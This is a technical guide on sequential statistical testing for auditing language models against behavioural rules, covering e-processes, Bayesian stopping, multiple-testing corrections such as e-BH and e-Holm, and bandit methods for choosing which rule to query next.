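Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, argue that a test can be anytime-valid without this loss of power. In their example with 100 normally distributed observations, an ordinary test detects an effect 91% of the time, an SPRT given the effect size in advance detects it 79% of the time, and a sequential test that must estimate the effect size from the data detects it 47% of the time. They show how to turn any test with a fixed sample size into an anytime-valid one that gives the same result at the end. At each step, the investigator reports the probability that the full test will reject the hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming that the hypothesis is true.

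For the 89-query test in the table, this number is 0.84 after 60 clean responses for a model at the tolerance. An auditor who has to stop there can use 0.84 as the error level for a follow-up test on new responses and still keep the overall error below 5%. But the number reaches 1 only when a pass is certain, which takes 85 clean responses in a row. The method makes an interrupted audit valid without weakening the full one, but it saves almost no queries for an auditor who wants a definite verdict.

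Several recent methods compromise by tuning the bets to a known deadline. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) trains betting policies for a fixed number of observations, which makes rejection before the deadline more likely and keeps the anytime guarantee. The learned policies are harder to interpret than hand-written rules. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) cautions that optimising a test only for a hard deadline does not reward earlier rejection. With yes-or-no data, such a test can stop early but remains conservative until the deadline is close.

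Planned designs can also be changed midway. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the techniques trial statisticians use to do this are formally equivalent to anytime-valid tests based on sequential e-values. For an audit with a firm cap and a few scheduled reviews, the group-sequential design is the better choice. If the cap may move or access may end without warning, the e-process is worth its extra queries.

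### Whether stopping rules matter to a Bayesian

A Bayesian auditor can check the results any number of times without correcting for the repeated looks, because the posterior doesn't depend on why the auditor stopped. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) says that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if the investigator judges significance by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the data's average probabilities under two hypotheses, each averaged over a prior.

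De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeat a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that supports this view. The simulation generates 20,000 data sets under each of two hypotheses and stops each one when the posterior odds reach 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Even with this optional stopping, among the data sets with posterior odds of, say, 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis is true about 3.5 times as often as the other.

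However, the simulation draws the true effect from the same prior that the analysis uses. De Heide and Grünwald show that the match can fail if the effect is a fixed value, as it is in any single study. The earlier warning about default priors matters because, according to them, most Bayesians use such priors.

The difference can be large in an audit. Suppose a Bayesian auditor gives equal odds to "met" and "violated", and treats all violation rates from 0 to 10% as equally likely under "met" and all rates from 10 to 100% as equally likely under "violated". After 11 clean responses, the Bayes factor is 22.9 in favour of "met", and the posterior probability of "met" is almost 96%. But a model with a violation rate exactly at the 10% tolerance produces 11 clean responses in a row 31% of the time.

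The 5% limit on the chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of 20 holds only on average across the violating models in the prior. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) calls this kind of guarantee "semi-frequentist". An e-process that spreads its bets evenly over rates of 0–10% guarantees the 5% limit for every rate above the tolerance, but it needs 43 clean responses instead of 11.

A Bayesian can also raise the posterior threshold until simulations show an acceptable error rate. In Sokolova and Sokolov's drug trials, stopping at a posterior probability of 97.5% gave false positives in 13.5% of trials. Raising the threshold to about 99.8% brought the false positive rate below the intended 2.5%, but the trials then detected a real effect only 69% of the time, slightly less often than with the e-process.

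*Knowing When to Stop*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a method that stops testing when the score is precise enough, rather than when it supports a verdict. Testing ends when the 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is narrower than 5 percentage points, or when more data barely narrow it. The institute ran nine evaluations to their planned length of about 2,000 trials and recorded where the method would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped 57–97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

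Those savings depend on the planned length of 200 questions with ten attempts at each, and a shorter plan would leave fewer queries to save. In a separate simulation, the method's nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, which the paper attributes to small samples. The method is useful for deciding when a benchmark score is precise enough, but its intervals don't guarantee that an auditor will reach a false verdict at most 5% of the time.

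### Stopping times in AI tests

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, measured stopping times in an audit of services that resell access to language models and might secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Their method, IRIS, uses prompts for strings of random digits, because each model's digits are biased in their own way. They normally fix the number of queries in advance, but also tried an e-process with a 5% error level and a limit of 200 queries.

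When 30% of responses came from another model, the e-process stopped after an average of about 28 queries if that model was a different size from the same family, and about 68 if it was unrelated. It detected both in over 99% of 2,000 runs. When all the responses came from the other model, the averages fell to about 8 and 17. These figures were comparable to the fixed number of queries the researchers would otherwise have used, so the e-process mainly added flexibility rather than reducing the number of queries.

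In the hardest test, the substitute was the same model with a different temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The e-process raised an alarm within 200 queries in only 0.95% of runs, because the two output distributions were nearly the same. This is not a failure of the audit, since IRIS is not meant to flag temperature changes. With honest services, the e-process raised a false alarm in 0.45% of runs and the SPRT in 2.35%, both below the permitted 5%.

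An e-process can also end far short of its threshold. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao compared ways of running a language model under a time limit, such as answering at once or sampling several answers. Gao replayed recorded responses from Qwen2.5 models on four benchmarks and tested whether one approach gave more correct answers before the deadline. The best-scoring approach varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached an e-value of 20, and the largest was 3.675.

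That comparison used 120 prompts, but the two approaches differed on only three of them. If the approaches are equally good, each of those three prompts is like a fair coin toss and can at most double the e-value, even if the auditor bets everything on it, so the e-value cannot exceed 8. An ordinary one-sided test would do no better, because its smallest possible p-value is 12.5%, the chance that three fair coins all land on a chosen side. To reach an e-value of 20, the auditor would need at least five such prompts, all favouring the same approach.

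## How are false verdicts limited across many rules?

An auditor who tests 46 rules, each with a 5% chance of a false verdict, can expect up to 2.3 false verdicts in the whole audit. To limit them, the auditor can require stronger evidence for each verdict. How much stronger depends on whether the audit must avoid even one false verdict or only keep false verdicts to a small share. In the running example, a rule tested on its own needs 36 clean responses in a row to pass. The strictest correction for 46 rules raises this to 81. If the auditor tolerates a small share of false verdicts and 40 of the rules pass together, each of those rules needs only 37.

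### How errors add up

Suppose a model's violation rate is just above 10% on all 46 rules. The auditor bets on a rate of 2% and passes every rule whose evidence reaches 20. Each rule then has an almost 5% chance of a false pass. If the rules are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is about 90%, and the chance of two or more is about two in three.

This is the worst case. A model that breaks a rule 15% of the time passes it with a probability below 0.5%, so 46 such rules would produce about 0.2 false passes on average. Most of the risk of false passes comes from rules that the model breaks slightly more often than the tolerance allows, and the auditor doesn't know how many of those there are.

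Statisticians measure the errors of a whole audit in two main ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false verdict across all the rules. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false verdicts among those announced, with the share counted as zero if the auditor announces none. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the FDR in 1995 and, according to *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026), recommended it for moderate and large numbers of tests. If an auditor announces 40 passes and two are false, the false share is 5%, which many people would accept, but the audit still fails by the family-wise standard because it contains at least one false verdict.

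An auditor who publicly accuses a developer of breaking particular rules should control the family-wise error rate, because the developer will contest each accusation separately and one false accusation will discredit the others. Clinical trials are similar, since one false positive can lead doctors to adopt an ineffective therapy (Hartog and Lei, 2025, *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*). The false discovery rate (FDR) suits screening, where a team picks rules for closer study and a false finding leads only to a second look.

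A certificate that the model meets all 46 rules needs no correction if the auditor issues it only when every rule passes at the ordinary threshold of 20. If the certificate is false, the model violates at least one rule, and the auditor must have passed that rule by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The certificate is hard to earn, however. With the cap of 102 queries per rule from the previous section, a model that breaks every rule 2% of the time passes any given rule in 91% of audits but passes all 46 in less than 2%. If the auditor publishes individual passes when the full certificate fails, those passes need their own correction.

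### Controlling the family-wise error rate

The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the rules. With 46 rules, each gets 5%/46, or about 0.11%, and the evidence threshold rises from 20 to 920. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most the sum of the 46 shares, or 5%. This holds however the rules depend on one another. It also covers both kinds of verdict, because only one of the two verdicts on a rule can be false.

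A stricter error level raises the number of queries far less than it raises the threshold. Passing a rule takes 81 clean responses in a row instead of 36. For a model with a 2% violation rate, the average number of queries per rule rises from about 60 to about 134. Failing a model that breaks a rule 30% of the time, with a bet on 20%, takes an average of about 57 queries instead of about 26. Correcting for all 16 models in SpecEval, which makes 736 tests, would raise the requirement only to 113 clean responses.

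Hartog and Lei study a less demanding method called e-Holm. The threshold for passing a rule is the usual 20 plus the shortfall of every rule whose evidence is still below 20. If six rules have no evidence, each falls short by 20, so the threshold for the others is 20 + 6 × 20, or 140, which takes 59 clean responses to reach.

The method works because the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on each other. The average e-value of the rules that the model violates therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. The e-Holm threshold is high enough that if a rule passes, every group of rules containing it has an average of at least 20. If a violated rule passes, the average over all violated rules must be at least 20, so at most 5% of audits contain a false pass.

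### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini and Hochberg's method to e-values and called the result e-BH. For 46 rules and an FDR of 5%, it has three steps:

1. Sort the rules by their evidence, from the strongest to the weakest.
2. Compare the strongest with 920, the second strongest with 920/2, the third with 920/3, and so on.
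3. Find the last place in the list where the evidence reaches its threshold, and pass that rule and every rule above it.

The table gives the requirements when the passing rules all have the same evidence and the remaining rules have none.

| Rules passing together | Evidence needed with e-BH | Clean responses in a row | Evidence needed with e-Holm | Clean responses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
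| 1 | 920 | 81 | 920 | 81 |
| 10 | 92 | 54 | 740 | 78 |
| 20 | 46 | 45 | 540 | 74 |
| 40 | 23 | 37 | 140 | 59 |
| 46 | 20 | 36 | 20 | 36 |

With e-BH, auditing a model that keeps most of its rules therefore takes hardly more testing than it would if the auditor ignored the number of rules. e-BH helps less in finding violations, because such a model breaks few rules, and a lone violation still needs evidence of 920 if the auditor counts violations separately. The auditor can instead put "met" and "violated" verdicts in the same list. This doubles the number of hypotheses to 92, but exactly one hypothesis in each pair is true, so the thresholds stay the same. Forty "met" verdicts would then lower the threshold for a 41st verdict to 22.4, even if that verdict is "violated". A developer could fairly object to an accusation based on that threshold, which is another reason to use the family-wise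 error rate for accusations.

Wang and Ramdas prove the FDR guarantee in a few lines. If R rules pass, each has evidence of at least 920/R. A falsely passed rule adds 1/R to the false share, and 1/R is at most the rule's evidence divided by 920. The false share is therefore at most the total evidence of the violated rules divided by 920. Each violated rule's evidence averages at most 1, and at most 46 rules are violated, so the expected false share is at most 46/920, or 5%.

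The proof holds however the rules depend on each other, because it only adds up averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the quantities are related. This is useful in an audit, where one model behavior, such as flattery, may break several rules at once. The original method for p-values lacks this property. With unknown dependence, its FDR could in principle reach 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/46 (about 4.4) times the intended level, or 22% instead of 5%.

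### What the false discovery rate does not promise

Suppose a model clearly meets 40 rules and narrowly violates six others. Once the 40 have passed, each of the six needs evidence of only about 22 to pass too. If the six are independent, at least one of them passes by mistake in about 23% of audits. The FDR is still only about 0.6%, because one false pass among 41 is a small share, so a low FDR offers little reassurance to a reader who cares about one of those six rules.

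An average over the whole list is also a poor guide to a part of it that a reader picks out later. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier theorem that a method that controls the FDR in every possible subset of its findings must also control the family-wise error rate. Wang and Ramdas offer a compromise for an auditor who selects some rules after seeing the results. The auditor still starts from 920 but divides it only by the number of selected rules that pass. For ten hand-picked child-safety rules all to pass, each would therefore need evidence of 92, or 54 clean responses, even if 40 rules passed in the full audit.

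More powerful methods widen the gap between the list and the single rule. Xu and colleagues' closed e-BH always passes at least as many rules as e-BH, with the same FDR guarantee. For every group of rules that might be the violated ones, it checks whether the group's average evidence is high enough for the share of findings that would be false if those rules were the violated ones.

Suppose 39 rules have 40 clean responses each, one rule has only 15, and six have no evidence in their favour. Ordinary e-BH passes the 39. Closed e-BH also passes the rule with 15 clean responses, whose evidence is only 3.6. If that rule were violated, it would make up one fortieth of the list of passed rules, which is half of the permitted 5%, so the method requires very little evidence for it. This is correct for the list as a whole, but it would be reckless to treat it as a verdict on that rule, since a model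 that breaks the rule 10% of the time produces 15 clean responses in a row 21% of the time. An auditor who publishes verdicts rule by rule should print each rule's own evidence next to its verdict.

### When one rule's labels give away another's

The e-BH guarantee requires the evidence on each violated rule to average at most 1 when the auditor stops. An e-process built from one rule's labels meets this requirement if the decision to stop uses only those labels. But an auditor of 46 rules uses the labels for all of them to decide when to stop. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the evidence can then fail to meet the requirement.

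The paper's example uses a fair coin. A gambler starts with $1 and bets half the money on heads at each toss, so the money grows by half on heads and shrinks by half on tails. A second stream of data shows each toss one step early. After the first toss, the gambler checks the second stream, plays on if the next toss will be heads, and stops otherwise. The four equally likely outcomes are $2.25, $1.50, $0.75 and $0.50. They average $1.25, although the coin is fair and each stream looks ordinary on its own.

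An audit can create the same problem when one response counts towards several rules. Suppose a judge scores a batch of responses for honesty on Monday and the same batch for flattery on Tuesday. Flattering responses are often dishonest too, so Monday's labels partly reveal Tuesday's. An auditor who uses Monday's labels to decide when to stop labelling for flattery is in the same position as the gambler.

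Wang and colleagues rule this out by requiring that each new response depend on earlier prompts, responses and labels only through the current prompt. The labels on a single response can be related in any way, and the auditor can use everything seen so far to choose the next prompt. In practice, an auditor who scores one response on several rules should enter all its labels together, before making any decision. The prompt must also belong to each rule's stated distribution, since a prompt written to elicit flattery is not a fair draw for a rule about copyright.

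*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) states that the auditor can apply e-BH at any stopping time if each rule's evidence is an e-process with respect to all the data collected. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, show that under this condition e-BH also remains valid when the auditor uses the results to decide which rule to query next.

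The Bonferroni correction remains valid even when the condition fails. The limit on the chance of ever reaching 920 covers every moment in a rule's own record, so it holds whatever prompted the auditor to stop. For e-BH, Wang and colleagues find that the worst possible inflation is the same sum as for p-values, which is about 4.4 times the intended level for 46 rules. Only a contrived leak of information would bring the inflation near that figure, but an auditor whose labels arrive out of order can't easily show that the leak is small.

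### Why a finding may be withdrawn

With e-BH, the threshold for each rule depends on how many others pass, so a violation of one rule can overturn the verdicts on the rest. Suppose an audit covers 46 rules, of which 40 have 37 clean responses each and six have no evidence. The 40 each have evidence of 23.4, just above the threshold of 23, so they all pass. The auditor then sends one more query on one of the 40 and finds a violation. That rule's evidence falls to 4.7, leaving only 39 candidates. The threshold for 39 is 23.6, which none of them reaches, so none of the 40 rules passes any longer. The 39 would pass again after one more clean response each.

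Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, consider this a serious defect because it gives researchers a reason to regret collecting data. They call a method carefree if collecting more data can never make researchers lose a finding. Such a method has to judge each rule by the highest level its evidence has ever reached.

These peaks are not e-values, because a violated rule's peak averages more than 1. In an artificial example with two related hypotheses, Tavyrikov and colleagues found that applying e-BH to the peaks raised the FDR to about 1.08 times the intended level. In a more ordinary simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses, the FDR stayed below the intended level, so the practical danger may be small. If the rules' evidence is independent, the peaks are safe to use without adjustment.

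The auditor can restore the guarantee in general by shrinking the peaks with a function called an adjuster, such as the square root of the peak minus 1. This also fixes the problem of one rule's labels revealing another's, but Tavyrikov and colleagues report an appreciable loss of power. In the running example, 40 rules passing together would each need a peak of 576 instead of 23, which takes 75 clean responses. With this adjuster, e-BH requires a lower peak than the Bonferroni correction only if at least 32 of the 46 rules pass together.

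With the e-Holm method, a verdict can stand even if the evidence later falls. Hartog and Lei prove that the method controls the family-wise error rate throughout the audit, so the chance that it ever passes a violated rule is at most 5%. It needs 59 clean responses for 40 rules instead of 75. The auditor must calculate each threshold from the evidence on all the rules at the same moment, and cannot combine peaks from different times. Like e-BH, the method also needs evidence that is valid with respect to all the data.

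If the auditor stops updating a rule's evidence as soon as the rule passes, that evidence can't fall. There are then always enough passed rules to justify the thresholds they met, so the list of passed rules can only grow. de Heide (2026), in *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence*, calls findings that later data never overturn "persistent". Withdrawals are a problem mainly for an auditor who keeps collecting labels on passed rules, for example because the same responses are also used to test other rules. That auditor can ignore the later labels without breaking the FDR guarantee, but would find it hard to defend a "met" verdict in public as violations of the rule accumulate.

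Adding rules can also overturn verdicts. If a developer adds four rules during an audit, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 920 to 1,000, and a rule that passed with evidence of 990 from 81 clean responses no longer passes. The auditor can avoid this by reserving some of the permitted error for future rules. De Heide proves that no method in a broad class of ways to combine evidence can treat an unlimited number of possible rules alike and remain consistent as new ones arrive. The rules need fixed weights with a finite total, so those far down the list must meet higher thresholds.

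### Is any rule broken?

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether a model breaks any rule, for example to decide whether a new version needs a full audit. The auditor can then pool the evidence against the hypothesis that the model meets every rule. Bharti and colleagues compare three ways to do this. The auditor can compare the largest evidence on any one rule with 920, which is the Bonferroni correction again. The auditor can also compare the average or the product of the evidence on all the rules with 20.

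Their main results are upper limits on the average number of rounds before an alarm. A round is one observation from each of k streams. The table lists the dominant terms for large k and small error level α, without constant factors.

| Way to combine evidence | One stream broken | All streams broken |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
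| Product | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Half average, half product | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

The product is fastest when most streams are broken, because each broken stream adds to its growth. If only one is broken, losses on the others outweigh its gains. The auditor usually doesn't know which case applies, so Bharti and colleagues recommend splitting the stake between the average and the product. The split is never much slower than the faster of the two.

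The researchers tested the methods on 250 simulated streams at an error level of 1%. With about 1% of the streams broken, the maximum and the average raised an alarm first, and the product still had not raised one after 1,000 rounds. With 30% broken, all the methods took about 140 to 200 rounds. With 75% broken, the product and the half-and-half method typically needed at most 50. The pattern was the same when the researchers checked a medical-image model for biased predictions on ten kinds of image. The product was among the fastest when eight of the ten showed a clear bias, and the maximum and average were fastest after they had corrected the model on all but one.

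The product does worse in a compliance audit with a tolerance. Bharti and colleagues test whether each stream's average is exactly zero, so an intact stream lowers the product only a little. When the auditor bets on a 20% violation rate against a tolerance of 10%, a rule that the model breaks only 2% of the time steadily lowers the product. If the broken rules have a violation rate of 30% and the others 2%, the product grows only if at least 21 of the 46 are broken. If all 46 have a rate of 30%, one query per rule will usually provide enough evidence, because 11 violations in 46 responses are sufficient. For the more likely case of one or two broken rules, the average or the maximum is the better choice.

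Multiplying evidence across rules is also less safe when violations of different rules are related. If each response counts towards only one rule, the auditor can multiply the evidence as the responses arrive. But suppose every response counts towards two rules that the model always breaks together, each at the tolerated rate of 10%. A violation then multiplies the product by 4 and a clean response multiplies it by 0.79. The average factor is 1.11, so the product grows on average even though the model meets both rules. Averaging the evidence is still safe in this case.

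An alarm does not identify which rule is broken, and the absence of an alarm does not prove compliance. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, analyse how much pooling can help show that something is wrong, and how much it can help show that a particular stream is broken. When several streams are broken to the same degree, evidence that something is wrong can grow faster by a factor equal to the number of broken streams. The other streams add no information about whether a particular stream is broken, so for that claim pooling can at best remove the penalty for testing many streams at once.

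Their method averages over every possible set of broken streams, then identifies the broken ones with the same group-by-group reasoning as e-Holm. It also lowers the thresholds when the number of observations is capped. They simulated a cancer trial with ten groups of at most 31 patients each, in which an ineffective drug helps 5% of patients and an effective one 25%. With the usual threshold of one divided by the error level, the error rate was only a third to two fifths of what was permitted, and they could lower the threshold by 40% to 52%. Across 41 scenarios, their method needed a median of 31% fewer patient outcomes to reach its first correct finding than a Bonferroni design with planned looks. The calculation assumes independent streams that share the same two rates, so an auditor could use it for rules with separate prompts and a common tolerance, but not for rules scored on the same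 responses.

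## Which rule should get the next query?

An auditor can use all the labels collected so far to decide which rule to query next, and the error guarantees still hold. If every rule will get a verdict, the order of the queries hardly matters, as long as the auditor stops querying each rule once it has a verdict. In an example with five rules, stopping this way takes about 2,800 queries, compared with 7,100 if the auditor queries all five equally until the last one has a verdict. But 96% of the 2,800 queries go to two rules whose violation rates are close to the tolerance. The order matters a great deal when the budget is smaller, because the auditor then has to decide whether those two rules are worth so many queries.

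### Why the choice does not affect the error level

Suppose an auditor keeps a separate e-process for each of 46 rules and looks at all of them before choosing a rule to query. Take one rule that the model violates, and let π be the probability, given everything seen so far, that this rule gets the next query. With probability 1 − π, the query goes to another rule, and the evidence in favour of passing this one stays the same, which amounts to multiplying it by 1. With probability π, the query goes to this rule, and the response multiplies the evidence by at most 1 on average. The average factor is therefore at most

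(1 − π) × 1 + π × 1 = 1.

This holds for every π, including 0 and 1. The evidence is still a test supermartingale, so the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 5%. The same argument covers "violated" verdicts, and *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* uses it for hypotheses of any kind. The auditor must still choose the rule before seeing the label and draw the prompt from that rule's stated distribution, instead of searching for prompts that make the model fail.

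P-values are less convenient here. When the results on one rule influence how often the auditor queries another, the p-values for the two rules become dependent, even if the responses are independent. Xu and colleagues show that running the Benjamini–Hochberg method at 5% on such p-values guarantees only that the FDR is at most 20%. With 46 rules, the auditor would have to run it at about 1.1% to guarantee 5%, whereas e-BH guarantees 5% when run at 5%.

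Choosing each query's rule based on earlier results distorts the raw violation rates. An auditor who favours rules with many violations will neglect a rule that happens to start with a clean run, so its recorded rate stays too low. Each rule's confidence sequence remains valid, which is another reason to publish intervals.

### Five rules and one tolerance

Statisticians study this kind of choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts to play next. An auditor wants to know which rules have violation rates above the tolerance, whereas the gambler in the best-known versions looks for the best arm. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare the search for the best arms to a contest and the search for all arms above a threshold to an exam, in which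 any number of candidates can pass.

They measure the difficulty of the whole task by a sum over the rules,

H = Σ 1 / (|pᵢ − qᵢ| + ε)²,

where pᵢ is the true violation rate of rule i and qᵢ is its tolerance. The precision ε is the distance from the tolerance within which the auditor doesn't mind a mistake. The table shows each rule's contribution to H for ε = 0, and the average number of queries for a verdict at the 5% level if the auditor bets on the true rate.

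| True violation rate | Distance from tolerance | Contribution to H | Average queries for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 100 | 28 |
| 2% | 8 points | 156 | 58 |
| 8% | 2 points | 2,500 | 1,260 |
| 12% | 2 points | 2,500 | 1,420 |
| 30% | 20 points | 25 | 20 |
| All five | | 5,281 | About 2,800 |

Both measures give about 95% of the total to the two rules near the tolerance.

The task has two versions. In the fixed-confidence version, the auditor sets an error level and tries to reach it with as few queries as possible. In the fixed-budget version, the auditor has a set number of queries and tries to make as few errors as possible. Locatelli and colleagues stress that results for one version do not generally apply to the other.

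### Dropping decided rules

With a fixed error level, the simplest good method is elimination, in which the auditor stops querying a rule once it has a verdict. This takes about 2,800 queries, the sum of the last column. Querying all five rules equally until the last verdict would take somewhat more than five times the largest entry (about 7,100 queries), because either of the two borderline rules may finish last.

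The saving grows with the number of clear rules. If a model breaks each of 45 rules 2% of the time and one other rule 8% of the time, elimination takes about 3,900 queries and equal allocation takes about 58,000.

*On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (Tirinzoni and Degenne, 2022) proves more generally that, for any sequence of queries, elimination never stops later than the standard stopping rule if both use the same threshold. Under the standard stopping rule, which many adaptive methods use, the audit ends only when the current data settle every question at the same moment. If the evidence on one rule crosses its threshold and then falls back while the auditor is working on another, these methods have to wait for it to recover. Elimination avoids this wait because it keeps the first result.

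In Tirinzoni and Degenne's experiments, elimination reduced computing time more than it reduced the number of queries. This is consistent with the large saving in the five-rule example, because the methods they tested already directed most samples to the hard cases, whereas equal allocation does not.

They also give a lower bound on the average number of samples for any method that always stops and gets the whole answer right with probability at least 1 − δ. For separate rules with yes-or-no labels, it reduces to

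ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ 1/kl(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where kl is the divergence from the earlier query-count formula. For the five rules and δ = 5%, this is about 1,980 queries. Elimination takes about 4,300 if the auditor applies the Bonferroni correction for five rules, which raises the threshold to 100. A better method might save some of that difference, but no choice of queries can make the two borderline rules cheap.

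### When the budget is fixed

The order of the queries doesn't change the total number needed if the auditor has enough to reach a verdict on every rule. With only 500 queries for all five, the auditor has to choose among the rules.

Locatelli and colleagues propose an algorithm called APT (Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding) for the fixed-budget version. The auditor first queries each rule once. Before each further query, the auditor calculates

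√n × (|observed rate − tolerance| + ε)

for every rule, where n is the number of responses for that rule, and queries the rule with the smallest value. For example, a rule with 16 clean responses scores 4 × 0.10 = 0.40, and a rule with four violations in 50 responses scores 7.07 × 0.02 = 0.14, so the second rule gets the next query. When the budget runs out, the auditor sorts the rules by whether their observed rates are above or below the tolerance.

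An auditor who knew each rule's true rate could divide the queries nearly optimally by giving each rule a share inversely proportional to the squared distance between its rate and the tolerance. APT approximates this split by estimating the distances as it goes. It doesn't need to know the budget in advance, so the auditor can stop at any time.

With K rules and T queries, the probability that APT puts any rule on the wrong side, ignoring rules within ε of the tolerance, is at most

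exp(−T/(64R²H) + 2 ln((ln T + 1)K)).

R describes how noisy the data are and is at most ½ for yes-or-no labels, so the first term is −T/(16H). Locatelli and colleagues also prove that, apart from constants and smaller terms, no algorithm can make the error shrink faster than exponentially in T/H, even if it is given each rule's distance from the tolerance.

The constants make the bound useless for planning an audit. For the five rules with ε = 0, the bound falls below 5% only after about 980,000 queries, more than 200 times as many as elimination needs. APT probably does far better than its bound, but the auditor can't cite the bound to support a verdict. The auditor can instead let APT choose the queries and use e-processes for the verdicts, since e-processes are valid however the queries are chosen.

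APT tries to avoid even one mistake. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, object that this goal can become meaningless. If a few rules are almost exactly at the tolerance, every method will nearly always get at least one of them wrong, however well it handles the rest. They minimise the expected number of misclassified rules instead. Their Logarithmic-Sample Algorithm (LSA) queries the rule with the smallest value of

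α × n × (observed rate − tolerance)² + ½ ln n,

where α is a tuning parameter, not the error level. The logarithm favours rules that have had few queries. Suppose a rule 2 points from the tolerance has had 100 queries. Under APT with ε = 0, a rule 10 points away has to wait its turn once it has had four queries. Under LSA with α = 1, it has to wait only after about 45.

The next table shows how 500 queries would be divided among the five rules. The first column assumes that the auditor queries the remaining rules in turn and drops each one after its average number of queries. The other two columns show the ideal plans, calculated from the true rates, that APT and LSA approximate.

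| True violation rate | Dropping decided rules | Ideal plan behind APT | Ideal plan behind LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | 9 | 162 |
| 2% | 58 | 15 | 219 |
| 8% | 197 | 237 | 31 |
| 12% | 197 | 237 | 31 |
| 30% | 20 | 2 | 58 |

Dropping decided rules typically gives verdicts on the three clear rules after about 220 queries and uses the other 280 on the borderline ones without settling them. Under the plan behind APT, the evidence on all five rules grows at a similar pace, though chance swings in the observed rates would make a real run less even. An auditor who runs out of money at 500 queries may therefore have no verdicts. The plan behind LSA gives the borderline rules very few queries. It gives the clear ones more than they need because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is too loose for low violation rates. With 2,800 queries, the same plan would give each borderline rule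 about 1,120.

Tao and colleagues note that APT's performance depends heavily on ε. A large ε keeps APT from wasting a small budget on a hopeless rule, but with a large budget it leaves close rules with too few queries. The best value depends on the budget and the unknown rates. In their experiments, LSA did better than APT and other methods in various settings, and its own parameter needed little tuning. They also show that equal allocation may need a budget on the order of K times larger to match the best method.

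The proof that LSA is optimal ignores constant factors, which are very large. For α = 1/20, it compares LSA with the best possible method given less than one hundred-thousandth of LSA's budget. The case for using LSA in an audit of a few thousand queries therefore depends on the experiments.

### Whether borderline rules are worth the money

An auditor who settles all five rules uses about 2,700 queries to learn that a rate of 8% is below 10% and a rate of 12% is above it. This is rarely worthwhile. The tolerance is a judgment, and few people who would accept a model at 9% would be alarmed by 11%. The three clear rules take an average of 35 queries each, so the same 2,700 queries could settle about 75 more rules like them. The extra queries are justified when a rule concerns serious harm, or when a contract or law attaches consequences to the exact figure.

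The simplest remedy is to cap the number of queries per rule. With a cap of 200, the audit of the five rules takes about 500 queries and almost always leaves the two borderline rules undecided. The auditor can still report a range for the violation rate of each undecided rule. If 16 of 200 responses break a rule, the confidence sequence with a flat prior gives a range of 3% to 16%, which rules out both a nearly perfect model and a very bad one.

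An indifference zone saves even more queries but makes the verdicts less reliable. The SPRT for 5% against 15% needs about 220 queries on average to decide all five rules, but it passes the rule with a 12% violation rate in about 18% of audits and fails the one with an 8% rate in about 29%. The precision ε in APT has a similar effect. Setting it to 5 percentage points lowers H from 5,281 to 528.

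The auditor can also weight the rules by severity, for example by giving serious rules a larger share of the permitted error. Suppose six of 46 rules concern serious harm, and the auditor reserves half of the 5% for them. Under the Bonferroni correction, the threshold for these six falls from 920 to 240, and the threshold for the other 40 rises to 1,600. The six rules then need about 20% fewer queries, and the others need about 8% more.

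Severity weights can also affect the order. A sensible priority is a rule's weight divided by the estimated number of queries still needed for a verdict. By this measure, a rule that the model breaks 8% of the time goes ahead of one it breaks 2% of the time only if the first rule is more than 20 times as important.

Serious rules usually have stricter tolerances too. Locatelli and colleagues' method allows a different tolerance for each rule without weakening its guarantee, but rules with stricter tolerances still take far more queries.

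### Looking only for violations

Some auditors, such as a safety team checking a new model version, may only want a list of the rules the model breaks. Because they don't need to certify that any rule is met, they can concentrate their queries on the suspicious rules and neglect those that look fine.

*A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control* (Jamieson and Jain, 2018) uses upper confidence limits to choose the next rule to query. Before each query, the auditor calculates an upper limit on the violation rate of every rule not yet on the list of violations, then queries the rule with the highest limit. A rule can have a high limit because many of its responses were violations or because it has had few queries. The auditor therefore gives each intact rule only enough queries to bring its limit below the rates of the broken ones, then keeps querying the broken ones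 until they join the list.

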